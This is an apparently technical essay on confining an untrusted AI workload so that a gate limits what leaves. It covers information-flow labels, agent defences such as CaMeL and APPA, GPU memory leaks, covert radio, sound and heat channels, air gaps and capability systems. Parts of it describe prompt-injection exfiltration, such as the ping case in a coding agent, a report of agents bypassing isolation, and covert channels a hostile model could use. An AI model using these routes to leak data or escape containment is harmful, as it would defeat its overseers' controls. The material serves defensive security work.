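SELinux adds mandatory access control to Linux. Its main method, type enforcement, assigns each process a domain and each file a type. The administrator's policy lists what each domain may do to each type, and the kernel (the core of the operating system) refuses everything else. In the inspector case, the policy could let the workload's domain read the records and write to a single pipe leading to the gate, but not use the network.

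The workload stays in its domain after reading a secret, so type enforcement doesn't track where the data goes. If the policy lets the workload write temporary files, and also lets an update program read those files and use the network, the secret can leave in two permitted steps. Someone has to search the policy for such paths.

HiStar, an experimental operating system, tracks the data instead. *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar* (Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues, 2006) tests it on a problem much like the inspector's. A virus scanner has to read all of a user's files, needs frequent updates from the internet, and is too large to check by hand. ClamAV, the scanner used in the test, has more than 40,000 lines of code. The paper lists many ways a hostile scanner on ordinary Linux could get files out. It could open a network connection, take over another process, or leave data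 in a temporary file for the update program to send. It could also signal with file locks, as in Lampson's trick.

On HiStar, the user's files carry a category that only the user's own programs may remove. A 110-line program called wrap starts the scanner, which must take on that category before it can read anything. From then on, neither the scanner nor any helper program it starts can reach the network or the update program. Data can leave only through wrap, which is allowed to remove the category and shows the scanner's result to the user. Even if a malicious update replaced the scanner completely, it could leak the files only through covert channels, which wrap limits by stopping the scanner after a set time.

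The user therefore has to trust wrap and the kernel, which had fewer than 16,000 lines of code, but not the scanner. Checking a 100-megabyte file took 18.7 seconds with or without the confinement, the same as on Linux. Starting a new program in the usual Unix way was much slower, taking 1.35 milliseconds compared with 0.18 on Linux.

HiStar achieves this by labelling almost everything a program can observe, including a file's length and the label itself. A program needs write permission to lock a directory, so a scanner that has read secret files cannot send a signal by locking a public one. A file's label is fixed when the file is created, and a process's label rises only when the process requests it. Zeldovich and colleagues did not know how to prevent leaks through timing.

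The virus scanner is easier than the inspector case in one respect, because its result goes back to the person who owns the files. The later, 2011 version of *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar* warns that publishing even one bit safely, such as whether any file is infected, would be hard. Labels can force every verdict through the gate, but the company still needs the limit of two bits a week.

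*Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions* (Krohn, Yip and colleagues, 2007) presents Flume, which brings similar tracking to Linux and OpenBSD. Any process can create a category, which Flume calls a tag, and decide separately who may add it and who may remove it. A user can let every program add the tag, and so read the user's files, while allowing only one small program to remove it and send anything out. Releasing data with several tags requires permission to remove each one. This suits the inspector case, since the company and the inspector could each give the gate the right to remove one tag, and the gate could release nothing unless both had agreed.

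Krohn and colleagues moved MoinMoin, a web-based document system with 91,000 lines of code, onto Flume. They replaced its scattered access checks with a security module of about 1,000 lines, and the change closed at least three security holes in the original. The new version was 43% slower when people read pages and 34% slower when they edited them.

### When the program is a language model

If a language model does one job and produces one answer, HiStar can confine it like any other program. An AI agent that uses many tools is harder to confine, because after it reads a confidential file, its label would block it from booking a meeting or searching the web, even if neither action had anything to do with the file.

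In an ordinary program, the system could label individual variables and work out which of them affected each action. But a language model processes its whole context together, so any part of the context can influence every output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes separating these influences as an open research challenge. The safe choice is to give every output the join of all the labels in the context, so that a restriction on any part of the context also applies to the output.

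Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, write a label as a pair (R, t), where R is the set of people who may read the information and t is how far the system trusts its source. Combining two pieces of information gives

$$(R, t) \wedge (R', t') = (R \cap R',\ \min(t, t'))$$

In the inspector case, only the company may read the records and only the inspector may read the prompt. Nobody is in both groups, so nobody may read the model's output until the gate allows an exception. The trust value matters because of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model in a web page or document. Once an agent has read an untrusted page, everything it does afterward is untrusted too.

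Four designs from 2025 and 2026, called FIDES, CaMeL, SPA and APPA, are meant to keep agents useful under these rules. FIDES keeps a running label for everything the main model has seen and checks each tool call against that label. It can also hide a restricted value from the main model and have a separate, quarantined model examine it, so the main model's label doesn't rise.

CaMeL divides the work earlier, between two models. One model sees only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. The other reads the untrusted material but cannot change the program. Each value carries a record of its source and who may receive it, and every tool has a policy that checks those records. The protection then depends on people writing each tool's policy correctly, as Girrens and Wang (2026) point out in *SPA*.

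Girrens and Wang's own system, SPA, also plans before it reads anything, and it checks the labels throughout the plan before running it. They tested it on AgentDojo, a collection of agent tasks with planted attacks. Adding label checks cut the share of completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0% and, under the attack they tried, reduced successful attacks to zero. Most of the lost tasks failed because an important action, such as paying an invoice, depended on information from an untrusted source. The drop therefore came mainly from the trust half of the label, and the results give little indication of how many tasks would be lost by keeping secrets in.

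APPA focuses on what an agent can do after a refusal. It checks each tool call before the tool runs, using the label the agent would have after the call. This catches a single call that reads a confidential ledger and emails it, which a check of the agent's earlier label would let through. When a call fails the check, APPA looks for an approved way to proceed. It may request approval for that one call from a designated person or program, or have a trusted program remove the sensitive details.

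An agent can also start a temporary copy of itself to read the risky material. The copy returns only an answer in a form fixed beforehand, such as a yes or no, a number within a set range or a choice from a list, and APPA discards everything else the copy read. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that even a choice from a short list can leak a few bits of a secret, and that a hostile copy can choose a false answer. By default, the answer keeps the copy's label, and only someone with authority over the policy can relax that label.

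Kravchenko and colleagues compared APPA with two ways of setting up FIDES, using three language models. Some runs used ordinary instructions, and others encouraged the model to follow instructions it found in documents.

| Design | AgentThreatBench: tasks completed | AgentThreatBench: attacks that worked | Bench-Corp: tasks completed | Bench-Corp: attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPA | 64–77% | 0% | 87–91% | 0% |
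| FIDES, label checks only | 56–74% | 0–31% | 36–45% | 26–35% |
| FIDES with hiding and quarantine | 24–74% | 0–25% | 36–46% | 27–35% |

With permissive policies, agents completed 90% to 92.5% of the tasks on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office workflows, so APPA hindered them very little there. Much of this success came from the ways agents could recover from a refusal. For one of the models, task completion fell to 35% without APPA's suggested remedies and to 56.5% without the temporary copies.

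The comparison with FIDES is less informative than it looks in the table. APPA's developers chose the FIDES policies themselves, and those policies did not express many of the rules that Bench-Corp tests, such as sending a document exactly once. On AgentThreatBench, the simpler FIDES setup completed more tasks than APPA with one of the three models, although it also let some attacks through. The test did not include CaMeL.

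These designs appeal to the inspector mainly because they can keep secrets from the part of an agent that uses tools, though not from the part that reaches the verdict, which has to read the records.

### Where labels fail

Labels work only if the kernel enforces them correctly. HiStar's kernel had only about 20,000 lines in 2011, including device drivers, but few people run HiStar. Flume relies on an ordinary kernel many times larger, and a single bug that gives an attacker full administrator powers would defeat it. Only very small kernels, such as seL4, have a mathematical proof that the code matches its specification. Highly secure systems are also expensive to build. According to the speech quoted in the Purdue notes, the computer maker Digital spent years and millions of dollars on one, then cancelled it in 1990 because the expected sales did not justify the cost. *Agent Security is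 a Systems Problem* reports that AI agents have bypassed ordinary isolation during one developer's internal tests.

Even a correct kernel will enforce a mistaken policy. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown sites, but its developers had put "ping" on the list of safe commands. Instructions hidden in a file could make the agent read a secret key and include it in the address it pinged, so the address lookup sent the key out. Such mistakes are more likely when the job keeps changing. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on a software issue and then to summarise it. Each request needs different permissions, and nobody knows them until the user types the request. The inspector's question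 is fixed, so the two sides can write the policy once and test it before the first run.

Labels can also go unenforced when data moves to another system. Zhou and Zhang (2026) note in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that sending a record to a hosted service for processing discloses it, even if the final report never leaves the company. If the inspector's model called an outside service to translate a document, that call would need to go through the gate too.

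Exceptions can weaken the limit over time. Hicks, Rueda and colleagues (2007) observed in *From Trusted to Secure* that many applications are hard to classify under rules based on security levels. The easy remedy is to exempt another program, but that enlarges the trusted computing base. HiStar also needed exceptions to run Unix software. Its Unix library can let a confined program reveal that it has finished, that it needs more storage, or what it has named a new file. A hostile program can put a lot of data in a file name, so Zeldovich and colleagues suggest that high-secrecy applications reveal only that a program has finished. APPA logs each approval and limits it to a single call, so old exceptions don't accumulate, but people who have to approve many calls may stop reading them carefully.

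None of this protects the inspector from the company. HiStar has no all-powerful administrator account, and the person who runs the machine has no special right to read other users' files, but this holds only while HiStar is running. Someone who controls the hardware can start a different operating system and read the disk, or change the kernel so that it ignores the labels. The inspector's model and verdict are both on that machine, so the inspector would have to trust the company's claim that the labels were enforced.

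## Separating memory, accelerators and networks

Labels don't protect data if a workload can read memory without going through the kernel. The processor's page tables prevent this, and similar tables restrict which memory accelerators and network cards can reach. These tables control current access to data, but they don't erase what an earlier job left behind.

### Page tables and privilege levels

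Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates to physical memory addresses using a page table that the operating system keeps for each process. The table maps memory in blocks called pages, usually 4 kilobytes each, and records whether the process may read, write or run what is there. Two processes can use the same virtual address and reach different physical memory. If the table has no entry for an address, the processor stops the program and hands control to the kernel. A process can't reach another's private memory by guessing addresses, because none of its own addresses map to that memory.

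Page tables keep processes' memory separate only if a process can't edit its own table, so processors have privilege levels. The kernel runs at a level that can change page tables. Ordinary programs run at a lower level and can enter the kernel only at fixed points.

A virtual machine contains a whole operating system, whose kernel manages its own page tables. The hypervisor adds a second set of tables. The first set gives an address within the virtual machine's own memory, and the second converts that into a physical address. A hostile workload that takes over the virtual machine's kernel can rewrite the first set, but it can still reach only the pages listed in the second. With four-level tables, one lookup can take 24 memory accesses instead of four, although the processor stores recent results to avoid most of this work.

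The company's hypervisor controls the second table, so it can still read every page that the inspector's workload uses. Secure processors encrypt memory for that reason.

### Why devices need their own check

Accelerators, network cards and disks can use direct memory access to copy data to and from main memory without going through the processor's page tables. A workload that controls an accelerator could therefore copy another program's memory or overwrite the kernel.

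An IOMMU (input–output memory management unit) prevents this by checking each device's requests against its own table. When the hypervisor assigns an accelerator to a virtual machine, it lists only that machine's pages in the table, and the IOMMU blocks requests for any others. Administrators can undo this protection by turning off the IOMMU or using a mode that lets devices bypass it. Two devices behind the same switch may be able to write to each other without going through the IOMMU, so the hypervisor should assign both to the same virtual machine. Linux can delay removing old entries to save time, which briefly lets a device reach memory that now belongs to another program.

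Accelerators also have page tables for their own memory. *PAGE404* (2026) describes systems in which the processor and the graphics processor (GPU) share one set of virtual addresses and move pages between their memories, which helps when a KV cache outgrows the GPU's memory. The paper reports a side channel created by moving these pages. NVIDIA does not consider it a security issue, because the leak is coarse and customers who distrust each other don't share the fast link between chips. The researchers reply that their attack doesn't require a shared link.

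### Where a prompt remains

A prompt reaches the server as text in main memory. The serving program unpacks it, inserts it into a template, converts it to tokens and sends them to the accelerator, often leaving a copy behind at each step. Ibrahim and colleagues put a new random marker in every prompt, searched the program's memory afterward and found 13 or 14 copies of each prompt. After twelve users had taken turns, the researchers could still recover prompts from eleven of them.

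Part of the cause is that when text outgrows its buffer, the program copies it to a larger one and frees the old buffer without erasing it. Ibrahim and colleagues tried clearing the KV cache and some of the buffers, which reduced the recovered text from 10.8 to 3.4 megabytes. Clearing the cache added at most 0.02 seconds per request. But prompts from as many users as before remained, because the cleaning missed some copies the program had made. Running part of the model on a GPU did not remove the copies in main memory either.

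| Place | How to clear it | How to tell that data remains |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory | Overwrite buffers before freeing them, then end the process and have the kernel clear its pages | Search a copy of memory for the marker |
| Accelerator memory | Overwrite it between jobs, or cut the power | Run a program that reads memory before writing to it |
| KV cache | Clear it after each request, including copies in main memory or on disk | Search for the keys and values of a known prompt, or resend the prompt and look for a faster reply |
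| Scratch memory and registers | Clear them before another program can start | Write a known value, then try to read it from another program |
| Logs and saved conversations | Turn off logging of prompts and delete saved files | Search the files for the marker |
| Crash dumps (copies of memory saved after a failure) | Disable them for the workload | Crash a test run, then search the disk |
| Swap (memory pages moved to disk) | Disable it, or encrypt it with a key that disappears at shutdown | Run short of memory, then search the disk |

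Deleting data inside a program may not release accelerator memory. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, reserves large regions of GPU memory and manages them itself to avoid repeated requests to the GPU. Logs can outlast all of these memory copies. Ibrahim and colleagues found markers in the log files of LM Studio, a desktop application, days later. After they changed one setting and restarted the application, new markers no longer appeared.

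A search for the marker finds only exact copies of the text, so it misses a prompt that the system has compressed, stored as tokens or converted into the numbers of a KV cache. Another approach is to fill the memory with new random data and check that all of it is there, which leaves no room for old data. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) tests whether a known 60-gigabyte block is in an H100's memory by timing the replies. The replies were clearly slower when a large language model had pushed part of the block out. However, a 60-gigabyte block leaves 20 gigabytes of an 80-gigabyte card unchecked.

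Both sides in the inspector case have reason to check for leftover data. The company could read a remaining copy of the inspector's prompt. Leftover records are also a danger to the company if another outsider's program runs next or the hardware leaves the building.

### LeftoverLocals and what changed

Scratch memory is a small, fast store that a GPU's processing units use during a calculation. In *LeftoverLocals*, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) showed that some AMD, Apple and Qualcomm GPUs did not clear this memory between programs. In their test, one program filled the memory with a known number, and a second program read the memory without writing to it first. If the second program found the number, the GPU was leaking data. The second program could be less than ten lines long.

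On one AMD card, an attacker could collect about 5.5 megabytes each time the reading program ran, or 181 megabytes over one query to a model with seven billion parameters. The attacker first identified the model by comparing the stolen fragments with publicly available models. The input to the model's last layer took up only 4 kilobytes, so all of it fitted in the scratch memory. The attacker could multiply that input by the public weights to recover the answer token by token. A few words were wrong or repeated, but the text was readable. Sorensen and Khlaaf simplified the demonstration by replacing one of the serving program's calculation routines with a more standard version.

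One set of AMD drivers already wiped the store, but as a separate job, so an attacker's program could run just before the wipe. Apple said its A17 and M3 chips contained fixes, and Qualcomm released a patch for some devices. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* lists driver updates from May 2024 into 2025 that add a mode that runs one process at a time and clears registers between processes. The mode is off by default, and it slows down systems that would otherwise run several processes at once. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *AMDGPU Process Isolation*, it also clears the scratch memory. An administrator can check that the mode is on by reading the file enforce_isolation, which shows a 1 or a 0 for each GPU partition.

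In February 2025, AMD disclosed another flaw, described in *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE*, that let a process read data left in the GPU's main memory. A test of scratch memory alone would have missed this flaw, which Linux 6.10 fixed.

NVIDIA said LeftoverLocals did not affect its devices. Sorensen and Khlaaf suggest that earlier research into similar leaks may have alerted the company. But clearing memory after use doesn't protect data while a program is using it. *GPUBreach* (2026) used Rowhammer, which flips bits in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing nearby rows, to gain access to the memory of other processes on an NVIDIA GPU. The researchers wanted an encryption key that stayed in memory for less than a millisecond, but copying the whole memory took over ten seconds, so they had to narrow the search. They filled the memory with their own data, let the victim run, and looked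 for pages that had changed to zeros. About 100 had, which told them where to look for the next key.

### Sharing an accelerator

Operators often divide an expensive accelerator among several users. The main arrangements leave different things shared:

| Arrangement | What each user gets | What remains shared |
|---|---|---|
| Time slicing | The whole processor, in turns | Memory chips, caches and anything the last program left in them |
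| NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) | Room to run at the same time as others | Processing units, caches and the effects of a serious error |
| NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) | A fixed share of the processing units, cache and memory | Driver, power supply and connection to the host |
| Dedicated device | A whole accelerator | The host's memory controller and IOMMU |

MPS is a poor choice for a hostile workload. In *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*, Han and Talbot (2026) sent up to 44 megabits per second between processes on an H100 by making them compete for the unit that fetches data. *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS* (2026) explains that a fatal error in one process can also stop all the others.

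MIG's partitions are much stronger, but researchers have challenged their isolation too. *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, cited in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (2026), did so by working out how the GPU stores recent address lookups.

Even separate GPUs in one server share the path to main memory. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) used this path to send 20 bits per second between two GPUs with almost no errors. At that rate, a workload could pass a 128-bit key to an accomplice in 6.4 seconds, compared with 64 weeks through the verdicts. The accomplice needs a program on the same server, so the company can prevent this by running nothing else on that server.

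### Air gaps and one-way links

The next step is to disconnect that server from every network, which creates an air gap. It is easier to check that no cable is connected than to check a list of firewall rules, and a configuration mistake cannot reconnect the server. But the records still have to get in and the verdict out. People often move them on USB sticks, which can carry malicious software in and far more than two bits out.

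A data diode is a link that can physically carry data in only one direction. Some commercial diodes cost more than $100,000, but Story and den Besten (2026), in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, built one for about $70 from two fibre-optic converters and a splitter. They ran fibre from the sender's transmitter to the receiver and covered the receiver's own transmitter with tape. The splitter sends some of the light back to the sender, whose converter needs an incoming signal to start.

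To enforce a release limit, a data diode must point towards the secrets. New records can then enter the server, but nothing can leave through that link, even if the workload controls the whole machine. A diode pointing outward can protect a power station's controls from attack while letting readings out, but it would also let a hostile workload send out every record.

The inspector case therefore needs an inward diode for the records and a separate outward path that starts at the release gate. The outward path can have its own diode to stop anyone from using it to attack the gate, but only the gate limits what leaves. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-security agency, requires similarly separate paths, with independent security checks in each direction, for systems that connect secret networks to others.

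People usually ask for a small return path on the inward link as well, so that the sender can tell whether its data arrived and the receiver can ask again for lost pieces. In Story and den Besten's tests, 6% of transfers made with netcat, a basic program, failed. Nearly all the lost data had arrived faster than the receiving program could process it.

Even a bare acknowledgement can leak. Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, consider a hostile receiver that sends each acknowledgement after either δ or 2δ seconds, to signal a 0 or a 1. The number of different messages that fit into a time t is

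$$N(t) = N(t-\delta) + N(t-2\delta)$$

because the last signal took either δ or 2δ. This is the Fibonacci rule, so the channel can carry

$$C = \frac{1}{\delta}\log_2\frac{1+\sqrt5}{2} \approx \frac{0.69}{\delta} \text{ bits per second}$$

If δ is one millisecond, the limit is about 690 bits per second, enough to leak a 128-bit key in a fifth of a second. Using more than two delays can raise the limit to 1,000 bits per second.

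Kang and Moskowitz's remedy, the Pump, is a trusted device between the two sides. It stores each message and acknowledges it immediately, so the receiver can affect the timing only by letting the store fill up. The Pump also adds random delays to make such signals harder to read. This reduces the leak without slowing legitimate traffic much, but doesn't eliminate it.

With a limit of two bits a week, the company should do without acknowledgements. Story and den Besten's program, pydiode, sends extra copies of the data and detects errors automatically. If a transfer still fails, the gate can send "unable to tell" at the usual time.

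### Radio, sound and heat

A disconnected computer still gives off radio waves, sound and heat, and a hostile program can vary them to send a message. *RAMBO* (Guri, 2024) wrote to memory in timed bursts, which made the wiring between processor and memory emit a radio signal. *TEMPEST-LoRa* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a video cable, even with the monitor switched off, to transmit to ordinary LoRa receivers, which collect sensor data over long distances. *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) signalled through USB power and collected transmission rates from earlier experiments, including those described below that used sound, heat and mains current.

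| Source of the signal | Measured rate | Conditions | Time to send a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video cable | 21,600 bits per second | LoRa receiver; the longest range, 87.5 metres, was at a lower rate | 0.006 seconds |
| Memory wiring | 1,000 bits per second at 3 metres; 100 at 7 metres | Desktop PCs and a software-defined radio; 2–4% errors at 3 metres, none at 7 | 0.13 or 1.3 seconds |
| Mains current | 10 or 1,000 bits per second | Current sensor on the power line | 13 or 0.13 seconds |
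| Internal speaker | Up to 20 bits per second | Microphone | 6.4 seconds or more |
| USB power | 0.2–1 bit per second | Administrator rights, and a charging phone or a clear view of a mouse | 2–11 minutes |
| Processor heat | 1–8 bits per hour | Heat sensor in a nearby computer | 16–128 hours |

None of these channels can copy a large set of records quickly, but even the slowest would leak a key much sooner than it would leak the verdicts. They need a receiver nearby and a program that can control the hardware closely enough. The inspector's workload might have that control if the inspector supplies its code as well as the model. If the company supplies and checks the code, the model would have to signal indirectly, for example by varying how much work it does. Guri tested three desktop PCs, so those results are a weak guide to a server full of accelerators, where the signals and background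 noise may differ.

The company can remove speakers, monitors and unused USB devices, keep phones out of the room, and add shielding or distance. A machine without speakers still makes noise, and *Mind The Gap* (2024) describes attacks that send data by changing the speed of processor or GPU fans. *Talking to the Airgap* (Staat, Davidovich and Paar, 2025) showed that malicious code can use the wiring of some small devices as a radio receiver, even though they have no radio. An accomplice outside could use such a device to send instructions across the air gap, and the inward diode would not stop them.

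## Enforcing the limit by withholding capabilities

An operating system with labels lets a workload attempt any operation and refuses those the labels forbid. A capability system can instead withhold the means of making the attempt. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names an object and gives its holder the right to use it, and a program can act only through the capabilities it holds. If none of a workload's capabilities leads outside, directly or through another program, the workload cannot send anything out by an intended route, regardless of what it has read.

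### References and access lists

Access rights can be shown as a table with a row for every program and a column for every file, where each cell lists what that program may do to that file. An access list stores one column with the file, while a capability system stores one row with the program. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that the two designs have different rules for changing the table. It says that the many people who have concluded the designs are equivalent, because both seem to hold the same information, are comparing only a snapshot.

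The designs also differ in how a program uses its rights. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* compares two Unix commands that copy a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the program two file names, so the program needs the right to open any file the user might name. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's command shell opens both files and passes them to the program, which then needs no other rights. Unix gives the program all the user's rights anyway, but a capability system would not.

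Relying on names can also produce a "confused deputy", a program that someone tricks into misusing its own rights. In the classic example, a compiler has permission to write to a billing file that its users cannot modify. A user names that file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrites the billing data. A release gate that let the workload name a destination could make the same mistake. If the gate instead holds a single reference to the inspector's address, the workload cannot choose the destination.

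A program can pass on a reference only if it also has a reference to the recipient. To give program B access to a file, for example, program A needs references to both the file and B. Two groups of programs with no reference between them therefore stay separate, because no program has the references needed to connect them.

### What the inspector's model receives

The company can write down everything the workload will hold when it starts:

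| Reference | What the workload can do with it | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and prompt | Read them | No writing, including to anything they refer to |
| This week's records | Read them | One folder, with no route to the folder above it |
| Working memory | Read and write | Empty at the start and erased at the end |
| Processor time | Run | A fixed period |
| The gate's input | Write one code | Accepts a number, never a reference, and returns nothing |

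The workload receives no reference to the network, the clock, the system log or any other program. It can start helper programs, but can give them only references it already holds. The lack of a clock also makes it harder for the workload to use the date to decide which part of a secret to send each week. A real workload would also need an accelerator, which is much harder to provide in a restricted form.

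Enforcing the limit means accounting for everything the workload can cause, including through other programs. Miller and Shapiro call direct access "permission" and the full range of effects "authority". The workload has permission to give the gate a code, and therefore authority to send the inspector two bits a week. If the company added to the workload's list a reference to a harmless-looking logging service that copies its entries to a remote server, the workload would have authority to send out all the records, even though the list contained no network connection.

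### The confinement check in KeyKOS and EROS

The company can draw up this list only if it knows what the inspector's program already contains. The inspector might have packaged the program with a hidden reference to the network. KeyKOS, a capability operating system from the 1980s, had a trusted component called a factory that could detect this. EROS, which Heiser (2002) describes as a redesign of KeyKOS, called the component a constructor. Shapiro (2005), in *The EROS Constructor*, explains how it works:

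1. The developer's software obtains an empty constructor from the metaconstructor, a trusted part of the system.
2. It installs the program and every capability that a new copy of the program should start with.
3. It seals the constructor, after which nobody can add more capabilities.
4. The client, here the company, checks with the metaconstructor that the constructor is genuine.
5. The client queries the constructor: would a new copy have any access to the outside world beyond what the client supplies?
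6. If the answer is no, the client supplies memory, processor time and any other references, and the constructor starts the program.

The constructor works out the answer in advance by testing each capability as the developer installs it. According to Shapiro (2005), in *Re: instance and instantiator*, a capability passes if it meets any one of these conditions:

- It belongs to a small set that the kernel provides and that is safe by definition.
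- It is both read-only and "weak".
- It leads to another sealed constructor whose programs would pass the same check.

Any other capability makes the program unconfined. The weak condition is needed because a read-only folder might contain a capability that permits writing, which a program could fetch and use to send data out. When a program fetches a capability through a weak one, the kernel makes the fetched capability weak and read-only too. If that is impossible, as with a capability for sending messages to another program, the kernel replaces it with one that does nothing. The condition about other constructors lets developers build large systems from many programs and still confine the whole.

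The constructor checks the program's references, not its code. This suits AI, since nobody can predict everything a language model will do. It also lets the company confirm, without reading the weights or the prompt, that the inspector's program has no outside connection.

The check works only for a program that the client starts itself. Miller and Shapiro compare it to buying a calculator in a box. The buyer can see that no wires come out, even without trusting the manufacturer. If the manufacturer offers the calculator on a website, the buyer cannot tell what it is connected to. Similarly, the company could not tell what the model was connected to if the inspector offered it only as a hosted service.

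The client must also trust the metaconstructor, because an attacker who can substitute a false metaconstructor and a false constructor can make any program appear confined. Like labels, the check does not protect the inspector from the company, because the company runs the machine.

### What Shapiro and Weber proved

In 2000, Jonathan Shapiro and Samuel Weber published a proof that this kind of check works. They mathematically modelled a class of capability systems that includes EROS, describing each operation a program can perform and how it changes who holds which capabilities. They proved that if a program's initial capabilities pass the check, no sequence of operations lets it alter anything outside except through capabilities that its client authorised. Miller and colleagues cite the result as covering any capability system that controls the transfer of data and of capabilities separately,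 and add that such systems can also enforce the rule against writing down.

The proof concerns a model, so it applies to a real machine only if the kernel and hardware behave as the model describes. Programs must be unable to forge capabilities. The read-only restriction must also hold, and Shapiro noted that a system can enforce it only for objects the kernel implements, because a program that offers a "read-only" service might secretly record every request. The client can also undo the confinement by later giving the confined program an outward reference.

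The guarantee covers intended communication routes but not covert channels. In an email quoted by Brian Brunswick (2005), Shapiro accepted that covert channels prevent a system from confining data absolutely, but argued that it can still confine capabilities. Shapiro explained elsewhere in the discussion that a receiver has no operation for turning a message into a capability. An accomplice who learns every detail of a file reference through a timing channel still cannot open the file. But the release limit applies to data, and the accomplice could receive the file's contents through the same channel.

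### Boebert's objection

In 1984, W. E. Boebert argued that an "unmodified" capability machine, one that controls access to memory by capabilities alone, could not enforce the rule against writing down. Later authors cited the argument as evidence that capability systems could not confine programs at all. Miller and colleagues set it out with two programs and two areas of memory, one of each at a low and a high level of secrecy. The system hands out capabilities according to the usual rules:

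1. The low program may read and write low memory. It also receives a capability to write to high memory.
2. The high program may read and write high memory. It also receives a capability to read low memory.
3. The low program stores its capability for writing to low memory in low memory itself.
4. The high program reads low memory, as the rules permit, and obtains that capability.
5. The high program reads a secret from high memory and uses its new capability to write the secret to low memory.

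Every step follows the rules, yet the secret has moved down. The argument depends on step 3, which works only if a program can store a capability anywhere it can store data. KeyKOS, EROS and most other capability systems have separate rights for reading data, writing data, reading capabilities and writing capabilities. Miller and colleagues let only data rights cross between the levels. The high program can then read data from below but not capabilities, so the attack stops at step 4. Capabilities remain the only means of controlling access, so the machine is still unmodified by Boebert's own definition.

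Miller and Shapiro reach the same result with a few lines of code. A trusted program creates a variable that can hold only one whole number, then gives the low program a reference that can only set it and the high program a reference that can only read it. The low program can therefore send numbers to the high program, but neither can pass capabilities to the other through the variable. The inspector's gate can use the same method, with outward as the one permitted direction.

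The reply is convincing, even though its co-author Shapiro designed EROS and had an interest in the outcome. In a 2003 comment that Miller and Shapiro quote, Boebert called the original paper "no more than an offhand remark". But the attack does work on systems where a capability is just a string of characters, such as the research system Amoeba. Many web services use access tokens and private links that work the same way. If the company's records contain an access token, a hostile workload can leak it through the verdicts, and whoever receives it can use it immediately.

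### seL4

Shapiro and Weber proved their result for a model of EROS, leaving a gap between the model and the code. The developers of seL4 closed much of that gap. seL4 is a microkernel, so it provides only basic services such as memory management, scheduling and message passing, and leaves drivers and file systems to ordinary programs. *Case Study* (Almatary, Mazzinghi and Watson, 2024) gives its size as fewer than 10,000 lines of code. Programs use capabilities to reach everything the kernel controls.

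*seL4 Enforces Integrity* proves upper limits on what a program can write and on how its authority can grow. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) describes a separate proof of secrecy, which establishes a property close to noninterference: changing only one program's secret at the start does not affect what another program sees. This rules out leaks through any stored state that the kernel tracks, including the kind of shared state that Lampson's lock trick used.

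Code can match its specification and still leak secrets. Suppose a specification requires a function to return "any whole number", and the programmer intends it to produce random ones. Code that always returns another program's secret number satisfies that specification. The seL4 team avoided this by removing such freedom from every behaviour a program can observe. The secrecy proof also relies on a fixed timetable, under which each group of programs runs for set periods in a set order. Otherwise, a program could send a signal by finishing early. By 2023, seL4's proofs totalled well over a million lines.

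seL4's developers first wrote its proofs for 32-bit Arm processors and later extended them to 64-bit RISC-V, an open processor design. The proofs do not cover timing channels, which researchers have been working to close with "time protection". Almatary and colleagues write that seL4's guarantees also do not cover attacks through devices with direct memory access, and that they assume the hardware is correct. In 2023, Buckley and colleagues described verification for multicore processors as unfinished.

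Because of these exclusions, the company could not claim that seL4's secrecy proof covers the whole of a typical AI server, which has many cores and several accelerators that read main memory directly. It could instead run the gate under seL4 on a small, separate computer with one core. The proof would then help protect the gate's code and keys from other programs on that computer, but it would not cover the server that runs the model.

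### CHERI

Operating systems such as seL4 usually control memory a page at a time. CHERI, developed by the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, adds capabilities to the processor and can protect a single byte. It replaces each 64-bit pointer, the number a program uses to locate something in memory, with a 128-bit capability. The capability holds the address, the limits of the memory the program may reach, and permissions such as reading, writing or running code.

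The processor checks the limits and permissions every time a program uses the pointer. A program can make a new pointer with narrower limits or fewer permissions, but not one with wider limits or more permissions. A separate validity bit, which programs cannot set, marks each genuine capability. If a program alters a pointer as though it were ordinary data, the processor clears the bit and the pointer stops working. CHERI also has separate permissions for loading data and loading capabilities, which defeats Boebert's attack.

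This lets developers divide one process into compartments. The software that serves a model might use one library to unpack files, another to convert text to tokens and a third to encrypt the verdict. In an ordinary process, a hostile file-unpacking library could read the encryption key. With CHERI, each library can have pointers only to the memory it needs, and libraries share data by passing a pointer instead of sending a message to another process.

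CHERI's basic checks do not stop a program from using a pointer to memory it has already released, which may now hold something else. Copies of the pointer can be anywhere, so the usual remedy, a system called Cornucopia, quarantines released memory while it searches the program's memory for old pointers and disables them. *PICASSO* (Gülmez, Sturm and colleagues, 2026) presents a processor that tags each pointer with the allocation it came from and looks up the tag in a table. Changing one entry disables every copy of the pointer at once, so the system needs to search much less often. This slowed a standard set of processor benchmarks by about 5%, and database and network programs by an average of 3% to 8%. The 5% is relative to an existing CHERI processor, so it excludes CHERI's own overhead, such as the extra memory that larger pointers take up.

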